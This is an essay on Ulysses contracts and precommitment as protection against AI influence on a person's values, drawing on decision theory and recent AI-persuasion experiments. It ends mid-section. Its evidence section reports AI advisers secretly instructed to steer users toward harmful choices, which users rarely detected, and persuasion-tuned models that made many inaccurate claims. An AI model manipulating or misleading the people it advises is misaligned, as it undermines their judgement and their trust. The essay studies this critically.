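# Self-binding and Ulysses contracts against AI influence on one's own values

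## What is a Ulysses contract, and why might someone want one against AI?

A Ulysses contract is a voluntary arrangement in which a person has other people or a device hold them to a present decision, even if they later object. The name comes from the Greek hero Odysseus, Ulysses in Latin, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing and survive. Today the term is most often used in medicine, for agreements in which psychiatric patients consent in advance to treatment they expect to refuse when ill.

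Ulysses contracts are a form of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later options because one expects to choose differently later. People precommit when they put savings into an account that stays shut until December, or hand over their car keys before a party starts. A commitment device is whatever does the binding, such as a lock, a penalty, a delay or another person's refusal. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Devices*, use the term more loosely, for any arrangement that people enter into to make their own plans easier to carry out. They call a commitment soft if breaking it has only psychological consequences, and hard if it has real ones. The person who makes the contract is usually called the earlier self, and the same person, when later subject to it, is called the later self.

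A person who expects AI to change their values could use the same method, and restrict in advance what AI systems may tell them or how they may use those systems. But the theory of precommitment developed around drink, money and anger, where people mostly fear a lapse rather than a change in their values, so it needs some adjustment to fit this case.

### The Sirens

In A. T. Murray's translation of Homer's *Odyssey* (1919), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens beguile everyone who comes near them, and that a heap of human bones lies around the meadow where they sit. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen, the crew should tie him upright to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. Ulysses explains the plan to his men and fills their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he longs to go to it and signals with his brows for the men to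 untie him, but two of them add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and set him free.

Ulysses had never heard the song, so his plan started from Circe's forecast of how it would change him. The ropes restricted him, and the crew enforced the restriction, although they could have released him at any moment. He also told them in advance to tie him with more rope if he pleaded for release. Without that instruction, he would have made an ordinary request, which he could take back.

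Ulysses stops his crew from hearing the song but leaves them free to row, and has himself tied up so that he can listen safely. A person can likewise bind information, so that whatever would change them never reaches them, or bind action, so that it reaches them but they can't act on it. Binding action lets Ulysses find out what the song is like, but it saved him only because the song stopped affecting him once he could no longer hear it. If he had still longed for the island a week later, he would have turned the ship around, and the ropes would have had to stay on for good. If an influence lasts after the contact ends, binding action temporarily only delays its effect.

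In Homer, the Sirens offer knowledge, though later retellings often make their song a matter of pleasure or madness. They claim to know everything that happens on earth, and they promise Ulysses that a man who stops to listen will leave wiser. An AI adviser also offers knowledge, which makes it more like the Sirens than a bottle of wine is. Ulysses had the bones of earlier listeners as evidence that he should not accept the offer. Someone deciding whether to listen to an adviser rarely has such good evidence, and listening sometimes does make a person wiser.

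### Strotz, Schelling and inconsistent preferences

People practised self-binding long before anyone had a theory of it. In *On Anger*, Seneca praised Julius Caesar for burning letters sent to his enemy Pompey by men who had seemed to be neutral or on Pompey's side. Caesar bound himself by limiting his own information, choosing not to learn of their disloyalty because it might have made him angry.

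The theory came from two economists working separately in the mid-1950s. In a 1956 article on bargaining, Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his army makes his threat to stand and fight believable. Robert Strotz was interested in people who restrict themselves for their own sake rather than to influence an opponent. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he used Homer's lines about the ropes as his epigraph and argued that a person who makes the best possible spending plan today will generally not follow it later, even if everything turns out as he expected.

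In Strotz's model a person standing at date $\tau$ picks the path of consumption $C(t)$ that maximises

$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction from consumption at date $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight the person gives it based on its distance from today. As the present date $\tau$ advances, the weights shift with it. Strotz proved that the person will confirm the old plan at every later date only if $\lambda(t)=k^t$, meaning that each further step into the future cuts the weight by the same proportion. With any other pattern, the person keeps changing his plans.

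*Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes hosted by Columbia University, describes someone who prefers 10 units now to 11 in the next period, but prefers 11 units two periods away to 10 units one period away. On Monday, for example, she might give full weight to Monday, a weight of 0.8 to Tuesday and 0.76 to Wednesday. She then values 10 units on Tuesday at 8 and 11 units on Wednesday at 8.36, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday, she gives full weight to that day and 0.8 to Wednesday, so the 10 units are worth 10 to her and the 11 units only 8.8, and she takes the 10. If Wednesday's weight on Monday had been 0.64, a second cut of one fifth, she would have valued the 11 units at 7.04 and planned to take the 10, which is what she does on Tuesday.

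Strotz thought that a person who notices this pattern has two sensible responses. He can precommit, by ruling out the later choice or attaching a penalty to it, or he can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan that he knows he will keep. Strotz's examples of precommitment include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, enlistment in the army, and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months. He expected people to regret such commitments while they were in force, since otherwise there would have been nothing to bind against. Such regret is therefore weak evidence that the contract was a mistake.

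He also argued that people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. People will make sacrifices to keep their options open as well as to close them. This uncertainty also counts against a contract on AI advice, since nobody can know in advance what a year of that advice will contain.

Strotz's consumer judges by the same $u$ at every date, and only the weights change. Strotz says explicitly that the change of plan does not come from new knowledge or an unexpected change of taste. This limits the model more here than it did for savings, because a person whose values have shifted under an adviser's influence has a different $u$.

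### Elster on reasons and devices

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made Ulysses the central figure in discussions of self-binding with his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His definition, as Verbeek (2007) gives it in *Rational Self-Commitment*, is roughly that a person binds herself if she does something now that removes some of her later options without adding any, and if doing it is easier than making the right choice later would be without it. Elster added that the binding must be deliberate and must set off some process in the outside world. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes has bound herself, but forgetting them at home does not count because it is not deliberate. A firmer resolution does not count either, because Elster thought that someone who has failed before will probably fail again.

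Elster returned to the topic two decades later in *Ulysses Unbound*. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) describes the book's main idea as a distinction between reasons for precommitment and devices for it. He also says he had come to see constitution-making as closer to binding others than to binding oneself, and notes that Ulysses had also stopped the rowers' ears. The opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), lists the reasons and the devices. People bind themselves against passion, against a change in their preferences, and against two varieties of time-inconsistency. They do it by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying access to them, or keeping themselves from knowing that they exist. Other people can help with any of these. Ulysses needed a crew, and a smoker who tells her friends she is quitting makes relapse more embarrassing.

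Elster lists preference change as a separate reason for binding oneself, and it is the one that fits the fear of AI influence. According to Verbeek, Elster advises people who foresee a change in their preferences to treat it like foreseen weakness of will and use a commitment device. Verbeek thinks this conflates two situations that call for different responses.

### Temptation and persuasion

In Verbeek's modern version of the story, Ulysses is walking home from the office to dinner with Penelope when he passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. If he goes in, a passer-by couldn't tell which of two things had happened. He may have acted against his own better judgement. Or he may have been thinking clearly, but his preferences had changed by the time his friends called out, and he now thought an evening with them was the better choice.

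Most of the research concerns temptation. Ainslie reports in *“Eyes open” self-control* that the standard definition of impulsiveness in behavioural economics is a temporary preference for an option that is worse by the person's usual standards, without any new information about its value. Shefrin (2025) observes that when economists talk about changing utility functions, they typically mean people who procrastinate or who abandon their plans about risk as events unfold. A tempted person usually keeps their old standards throughout, so they later judge the lapse by those standards and regret it. That regret is some evidence that binding themselves in advance would have been worthwhile.

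Someone who has been persuaded to change their values may not regret it. An argument, or the same suggestion heard two hundred times, can change their standards, perhaps permanently. They then look back using the new standards and may be a little embarrassed by what they used to believe. Their contentment doesn't show whether they needed a contract, because people can be equally content whether an AI adviser manipulated them or gave them a good argument. The same problem arises when a contract works, because the person it shielded will probably be glad of it but will be judging it by the values it kept in place.

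Not every unregretted change is suspect. Strotz supposed that most people are born impatient and that parents and society train them out of it, sometimes so thoroughly that their tastes themselves change. An adult brought up this way has no use for precommitment and does not want the old impatience back. If she accepts that kind of upbringing as a good way to change, the change is endorsed. Value drift is a change of values by a process the person does not accept, such as manipulation or mere repetition. Telling the two apart requires looking at how the change came about.

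Expecting to change is not enough to justify binding oneself. In a lecture on self-command, available from Tanner Lectures (2024), Schelling points out that ordinary moods alternate without discrediting one another. For example, a man who has just had breakfast has no appetite, but he can still give a sensible answer about dinner. Verbeek describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent and has noticed what happens to slightly older boys. Verbeek says Mark should not swear off girls for life while he still can, because he has no reason to distrust the judgement of the sixteen-year-old he will become, and what is good for him will also have changed by then. Ulysses outside the bar does have a reason, since he will be deciding in a hurry and may weigh the evening wrongly. On this account, the case for binding depends on having grounds to distrust one's later judgement.

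Verbeek also argues, against Elster, that a decision alone can often make restraints like Ulysses's ropes unnecessary. Once Ulysses has decided to go home, he has a reason not to reconsider unless he learns something new. That seems right in the bar example, where nothing about beer or dinner has changed since the afternoon. A decision helps much less against an adviser who raises new considerations every day, since any of them might be a good reason to reconsider. Verbeek allows that time pressure can justify sticking to a plan even then, but a year of conversation doesn't create that kind of pressure.

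### An example: Ruth

Ruth, an invented character, is a 44-year-old hospital pharmacist. For twelve years she has given a tenth of her salary to people much poorer than she is. She has considered the usual objections and kept giving. Next month she will start using an AI adviser every day for a year, for help with her household budget, her work, her children's schooling and letters she finds hard to write. Those conversations are her "exposure", meaning her contact with AI output that might affect her values.

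She has missed a payment before, felt bad about it and caught up. She worries more that she will lose her commitment to giving a tenth for bad reasons and be quite happy about it afterwards. In a year's time, she might look back on it as a phase, even though no argument had changed her mind, only many small remarks about what she deserves and what other people on her salary do. She accepts that she could be wrong about giving, and if she is, she would like to find out from a good argument.

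## How far can AI systems shift what people believe and value?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, talking for about ten minutes with an AI system that was trying to persuade them moved people's political opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. Most of that change faded within months. The evidence on moral judgements is thinner, and these experiments did not follow anyone through months of everyday use, which Ruth is about to begin.

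### Political opinions

The broadest evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 *Science* paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They tested 19 large language models, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in more than 91,000 conversations with UK adults about 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The study measured persuasion as how much further these people moved than a control group that had no such chat. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. A chat with an earlier version of GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message written by the same model.

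Hackenburg and his colleagues tested what makes a model more persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In one post-training method, a second model scored at least twelve possible replies at every turn and sent the one it predicted would persuade best. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The choice of instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, and the most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence.

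Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about half a point. That is limited comfort to Ruth, because the models in the experiment had just a person's opening opinion, a short explanation of it and a few demographic details, whereas her adviser will have a year of her letters and household budgets.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' factual claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, they rated 62% of claims as accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts may not always make it more persuasive, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction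 to four newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Three became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1 became clearly less persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

A ten-point shift would be less worrying if an articulate friend could produce the same effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, who argued by text for the same ten British policy positions and could win up to £1,000. The groups included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers who worked for a fundraising firm.

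| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI kept its lead. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So its advantage seems to come mostly from volume, and a person could remove much of it by insisting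 on short, slow answers. People also judged the claims poorly, since the number that were false had almost no bearing on whether they felt that the persuader had made things up.

The last experiment in the series is closest to Ruth's case because it was about giving to charity. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21. Nobody tested whether an AI could talk people out of giving, though the skill seems unlikely to work in only one direction. A one-off decision about £1 is also very different from a decision about a tenth of a salary.

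These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and among those who replied, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. Earlier follow-ups, done after shorter intervals, found that more of the effect remained. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

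Firmly held views also seem to move less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that, in the same research, support for a less partisan ballot measure rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics. Ruth has given a tenth of her salary for twelve years and knows the usual objections, so her commitment is probably more like party loyalty than an opinion about a ballot measure.

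### Moral judgements

People can change their political opinions without changing their values. For example, someone might change their mind about the minimum wage because they learned something about employment. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, came closer to studying values by asking people about everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

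In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six such dilemmas, then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI, but attributing the advice to him made no detectable difference to how far it shifted their answers.

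The second study tested whether a bad record would weaken an adviser's influence. First, 490 people asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave some of them sensible answers and others nonsense, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. They then read the first study's advice about the laptop or a similar dilemma, presented as coming from AdviceAI. People who had seen the nonsense trusted AdviceAI much less, but its advice moved them just as far. Selfish advice moved people 22 points, while altruistic advice moved them 15. That difference might worry Ruth, although most people started nearer the altruistic end and so had more room to move toward the selfish one.

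In their third study, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people a recommendation to take the higher price, along with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones about laptops becoming sentient and fortune-telling squirrels. The good reasons persuaded people no better than the recommendation alone. The absurd ones backfired and made people more altruistic. The researchers conclude that people mostly defer, adopting a view because the adviser holds it, as long as nothing in the advice looks obviously wrong.

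If that is right, it is a problem for someone who wants to change only in response to good arguments. Ruth could accept a recommendation and believe that the reasons had convinced her, when the recommendation alone would have changed her mind. But people may defer on familiar questions and still respond to information that is new to them. The good reasons in the laptop case were that $100 is useful and that the uncle would probably understand, and most people could have thought of both already. In the political experiments, where the models could offer many unfamiliar facts, the number of claims did predict persuasion. Also, a changed answer about somebody else's laptop, given minutes after the advice, does not show that anyone came to value honesty less.

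### Advisers with a hidden aim

In those experiments the AI argued or advised openly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers that secretly worked against the user. The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again. One version of the AI tried to help, while another had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option.

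With the manipulative version of the AI, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of the financial cases and 42% of the personal ones. With the helpful version, they did so in 28% or 36% of the financial cases (the paper gives both figures) and 13% of the personal ones. A third version, which had a hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, was no more effective than the manipulative version, which had only the hidden aim. The sample was small and nobody stood to lose real money, so the rates may not carry over to real decisions.

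The participants' opinions of their advisers may matter more for self-binding than the rates do. About 87% of people who used the basic manipulative version called it helpful, and only 13% of those in the financial scenarios and 8% in the personal scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. A person who plans to stop using an adviser once it starts manipulating them therefore probably won't notice when it does.

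### Ordinary conversations

Most people who talk to an AI are talking to one that hasn't been told to change their minds. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked whether the influence of these ordinary conversations is good or bad. They used deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses a policy in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers the same survey before and after. Many people would accept this as a good way to change one's mind, whichever way the answers move, so it is a fair model of what an endorsed change might look like in politics.

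The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals that had already been through a deliberative poll, while a control group chatted about travel. The researchers instructed the models to act as discussion partners rather than to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, and the travel chats produced no such pattern. This is evidence for being open to such conversations, since a person who avoided them all would miss changes of mind that they might well have welcomed.

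The match was only partial. Deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on these questions, but the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. They also warn that two processes can move opinions in the same direction by different means. Because the comparison uses averages over many people, it can't show whether any one person's change was a good one. It also can't be made for a question like how much a pharmacist should give away, because there is no deliberative poll on it.

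Another reason for calm is that experiments force people to pay attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. In their experiments with over 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had seen them, but a campaign would find it hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot. Newer models are more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that they raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for an advertisement. Campaigns would still find it hard to reach voters this way, but that gives less protection to someone like Ruth, who will open the conversation herself every day. She is safer because she will mostly be asking about school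 forms and because, as far as she knows, nobody has told her adviser to change her mind about giving.

### A year of small remarks

The follow-ups show how long the effect of a conversation lasts after it ends. They don't show what happens when another conversation starts the next morning, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that each day's conversation pushes Ruth's attitude by $d$ points, always in the same direction, and that a fraction $r$ of any push survives to the next day. Over time the total approaches

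$$\frac{d}{1-r}$$

If about 40% of a push remains after a month, as in the *Science* experiments, then $r$ is roughly 0.97 and the total approaches 33 times the daily push. A daily remark that moves her by 0.3 points, far too little for her to notice, would add up to a shift of about ten points within a few months, and the shift would last as long as the remarks continued.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that small pushes add up, but people may get bored with a repeated remark or start to resist it. It also assumes the adviser always leans the same way. If it encouraged generosity one day and self-care the next, most of the effect would cancel out. The points measure an attitude on a survey scale, and a person can drop ten points and keep donating as before. Still, the fact that the effect of a single conversation fades is not much reassurance about daily ones.

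### Does it help to know that the adviser is an AI?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI apparently does little to reduce its influence. In one of the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued for the immigration policy while claiming to be either a human or an AI. The two versions were equally persuasive straight afterwards, with no detectable difference five weeks later. In the moral advice study, the made-up philosopher was no more influential than ChatGPT. People can learn from a label where advice comes from, but not which claims are false or whether the adviser has a hidden aim. Blatant absurdity in the advice was the only warning sign in these experiments that made people resist it, and a competent adviser will rarely give blatantly absurd advice.

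Ruth can reasonably assume that an AI could change her opinions, perhaps without her noticing, and that she couldn't judge its influence well from how much she distrusts the adviser or how satisfied she is with it. She can't conclude that a year of budgeting help will change what she cares about. Average effects are also a poor guide to how any one person will respond, and they can obscure rare, severe cases such as the delusions that some people have developed during heavy chatbot use. On Verbeek's account, a person needs grounds to distrust their later judgement before binding themselves. The studies of deference and hidden aims give Ruth some grounds, which are strongest where an adviser recommends how she should live or where someone else profits from her choices. Those grounds are much weaker for a conversation in which she asks for the best arguments on both sides and takes a week to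 think about them.

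## When is it rational to refuse information in advance?

In standard decision theory, a person about to make a choice has no reason to refuse free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for anyone who will respond to the information as it warrants and will still want the same things afterwards. Someone considering a Ulysses contract doubts that she will meet one or both of these conditions. Refusing can then be rational, but only if she expects to lose more by responding badly than she would gain when the information is good.

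### Good's theorem

According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Hosiasson made much the same argument before Good, in an article published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved the result even earlier, in a note published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

Suppose a person must pick one option $f$ from a list, and $u(f)$ measures how good the outcome is for her. Before picking, she can learn the answer to a question. Exactly one of the possible answers $E_1, E_2, \dots$ is true, and she gives each a probability $p(E_i)$. Good's theorem is that

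$$\sum_i p(E_i)\,\max_f \mathrm{E}[u(f)\mid E_i]\;\geq\;\max_f \mathrm{E}[u(f)]$$

The left side is the value she expects if she learns the answer and then picks whatever looks best. The right side is the value she expects if she picks now. The two are equal only when some option is best whatever the answer is.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet. But horse A has a three-quarters chance of winning if it rains, and horse B has the same chance if it is sunny. Someone who reads an accurate weather forecast before betting can back the right horse, for an expected gain of 25 cents in either weather.

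Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing it to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income could impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. The tailored scheme yields at least as much income in every state, and therefore in total. The states stand for the possible answers, and their populations for the probabilities. Looking first lets a person choose the best option for each answer instead of one option for all of them.

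Information is "free" here only if a person gives up no money, time or opportunities to get it, so the theorem does not imply that anyone should read everything before acting. The forecast may still mislead her on the day, but under the theorem she can't expect in advance to do worse by reading it.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The proof assumes that the person updates by conditionalization, meaning that when she learns $E$, she adopts the probabilities she had previously assigned on the supposition that $E$ was true. Neth points out that the proof also requires her to be certain in advance that she will do this, and that few people have grounds for such certainty. In his example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 or losing $2. She should not bet, and the first toss does not help her predict the second. But she thinks there is a chance $\varepsilon$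 that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and, after seeing heads, become confident enough of tails to bet on it. She therefore expects to lose $\varepsilon/2$ dollars by watching the first toss, so she should not watch it.

In another of Neth's cases, the coin may be biased, so the first toss is useful. Watching it gains Ann a third of a dollar on average if she reacts properly, and costs her two dollars if she overreacts. She should look away only if she thinks the chance of overreacting is above one in seven. Neth also proves that for anyone with any doubt about her own updating, there is some possible choice where she should refuse free information, as long as her errors are unrelated to which option is best. This doesn't make refusing information rational in general. If Ann overreacts one time in ten, she should still watch the biased coin.

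Good's proof also uses the same utility function $u$ before and after learning. Neth keeps this assumption and sets aside experiences that change what a person wants, but a contract against AI influence largely concerns such changes. A person who makes one may expect to update her beliefs well and still choose differently, because she will judge the outcomes by different values.

Other assumptions matter less for self-binding, though a contract might rest on them too. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first find out who the villain is. She would rather not, because knowing would spoil the novel and so change how good her options are. Listening to an adviser that keeps a record of its users could have a similar effect, because Ruth would be showing it which arguments move her.

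Ahmed and Salow question whether people can always tell exactly what they have learned. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point to 60 positions. A person who glances at it can narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones but can't tell exactly which three. If the hand is at 53, she is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. So whenever the true number is odd, a glance makes "even" look more likely, and vice versa. If she can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar, she knows that a glance will lead her to buy the losing bet. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this description of what she learns. There is also a dispute about people whose beliefs or desires are too vague for exact numbers. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to them under the plausible existing decision theories.

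The standard defence of the theorem, which Wheeler describes as lore, is that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning, so the information was never free. A defender could count a change of values as one such cost of a conversation. That would save the theorem, but Ruth would still have to work out whether the conversation was worth having. Ahmed and Salow offer more useful advice, which is to make what one does depend on the answer to a question, so looking first is worthwhile when it achieves this. If Ruth wants her giving to depend on whether an argument is sound, listening helps her only to the extent that her reaction also depends on its soundness.

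### A worked example

Suppose that Ruth's adviser will at some point offer her an argument for ending her donations. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the argument will be sound, meaning that stopping really would be better by the values she has now. Acting on it then gains 10 units of whatever she cares about. If it is specious, acting on it loses 10. Holding firm gives 0. The AI convinces her with probability 0.9 if the argument is sound, and with probability $q$ if it is specious. If she acts whenever she is convinced, she expects

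$$0.3\times 0.9\times 10-0.7\times q\times 10=2.7-7q$$

A perfect updater would also ask how easily the AI could have convinced her of a specious argument, and would act only if the argument was now more likely to be sound than not. She therefore expects the larger of $2.7-7q$ and 0. (This holds for $q$ up to about 0.96. Beyond that, specious arguments convince so reliably that failing to be convinced becomes a reason to act.)

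| $q$ | Chance the argument is sound, once she is convinced | Acts whenever convinced | Perfect updater | Effect of binding on someone who acts whenever convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | +1.3 | +1.3 | loses 1.3 |
| 0.386 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.8 | 0 | gains 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | −3.6 | 0 | gains 3.6 |

At $q=0.9$, the argument would have convinced Ruth whether or not it was sound, so being convinced is no evidence for it, and the chance that it is sound stays at 0.3. A perfect updater would listen and carry on giving. Ruth expects to lose 3.6, and a contract that keeps her from hearing the argument, or from acting on it, brings her back to 0. The contract is worth the difference between the perfect updater's result and her own. At $q=0.2$, she already does as well as a perfect updater, and the same contract would leave her 1.3 worse off.

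The decision also depends on how bad a mistaken change would be. If the loss were 5 instead of 10, perhaps because she could resume her donations after a few months, the break-even value of $q$ would rise from 0.386 to about 0.77, and she would have reason to listen to a much less reliable adviser.

Ruth also doesn't know $q$. If she thinks 0.2 and 0.9 are equally likely, she expects to lose 1.15 by listening, so binding is better than trusting herself. If she could find out which it is before deciding, she would listen to the good adviser, gaining 1.3, and bind herself against the bad one, for an average gain of 0.65. Testing the adviser is therefore better than binding herself without a test, provided that the test reduces her payoff by less than 0.65 and doesn't depend on her own impression of the adviser. The experiment with hidden aims suggests that her impression would be a poor guide.

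The persuasion experiments don't give a value for $q$, because they mostly measured how far people's views moved, not how often they moved towards a mistake. The moral advice study suggests that $q$ could be close to 0.9 on familiar questions, since good reasons persuaded people no better than a bare recommendation did. The value is probably lower when Ruth asks about something she can check, such as the dose of a drug.

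### Trusting one's later beliefs

Ruth's distrust of her later judgement seems to conflict with the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Let $P$ be her probabilities now and $P_t$ her probabilities at a later time $t$. For any claim $A$, the principle is

$$P(A\mid P_t(A)=x)=x$$

If she supposes that she will be 80% confident of something next year, she should be 80% confident of it now, under that supposition. Her present confidence should therefore equal the average of the levels she might reach later, weighted by how likely each is.

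Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, supports the idea with a weather forecaster who announces in the evening that there is a 50% chance of rain. His own procedures guarantee that the morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. His evening forecast is defective because he could have lowered it already. Van Fraassen notes that anyone who updates by conditionalization satisfies the principle automatically.

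The worked example illustrates this. At $q=0.2$, if Ruth updates perfectly, she has a 0.41 chance of being convinced and ending up 66% confident that the argument is sound, and a 0.59 chance of ending up about 5% confident. Her expected confidence is therefore 30%, the same as today. If she instead fully believes whatever convinces her and dismisses whatever doesn't, then at $q=0.9$ she has a 90% chance of ending up certain. Her expected later confidence is then 90%, although she is only 30% confident today. It would be absurd for her to resolve this conflict by adopting the higher figure before hearing the argument.

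The best-known exception to the reflection principle comes from Christensen (1991), who criticised the principle in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*. Someone who expects to take a drug that will make her sure she can fly has no reason to think now that she will be able to fly. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, makes the same point about the opinions a person will form when drunk, which she is right to discount while sober. Forgetting is another exception, since someone who is sure of what she ate this morning will be unsure in a year, but that shouldn't weaken her belief today.

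Van Fraassen has two replies. When a drug or a hypnotist has taken over, he thinks that what the person says no longer expresses her own opinions, so reflection doesn't apply to it. When she remains in control, she should commit herself to changing her mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who learns that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that he will have this deficiency for the next five years. According to van Fraassen, the scientist shouldn't simply predict his conversion, but should take care not to treat a growing sympathy for materialism as his considered opinion.

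Neither reply fully fits Ruth's case. After a year of small remarks she will still be thinking, working and managing her budget, so it would be strange to deny that her opinions are hers. She can resolve to change only for good reasons, but she may be unable to tell whether the reasons or the recommendation moved her. Van Fraassen concedes that there is a continuum between mind-death and careful learning, with fear, fatigue and infatuation in between. His resolution to take care is worth making and may be enough for some people, but a person with evidence that it will fail has to include that failure in her predictions about herself.

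Many philosophers therefore restrict the principle. Richard Jeffrey proposed applying it only to changes of mind that the person now regards as reasonable. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's original version as about learning, or favourable changes in general. On this reading, Ruth should trust a later belief to the extent that she expects to reach it by learning something. She isn't incoherent if she trusts it less. *Diachronic Dutch Books* reports the philosopher Briggs's view that people who violate reflection in the usual counterexamples are expressing self-doubt, which can be coherent.

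### Trusting one's later values

In the worked example, a later mistake counts as a loss by the values Ruth has today. Van Fraassen gives a reflection principle for values that might forbid this. He imagines a boy, Pierino, to whom one block is worth three marbles, but who knows that in a year one marble will be worth three blocks to him. Today he would willingly sell three marbles for one block, and next year he would buy them back for nine blocks. He can foresee that he would end up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. To avoid such trades, his present valuation must lie within the range of valuations he thinks he may have later.

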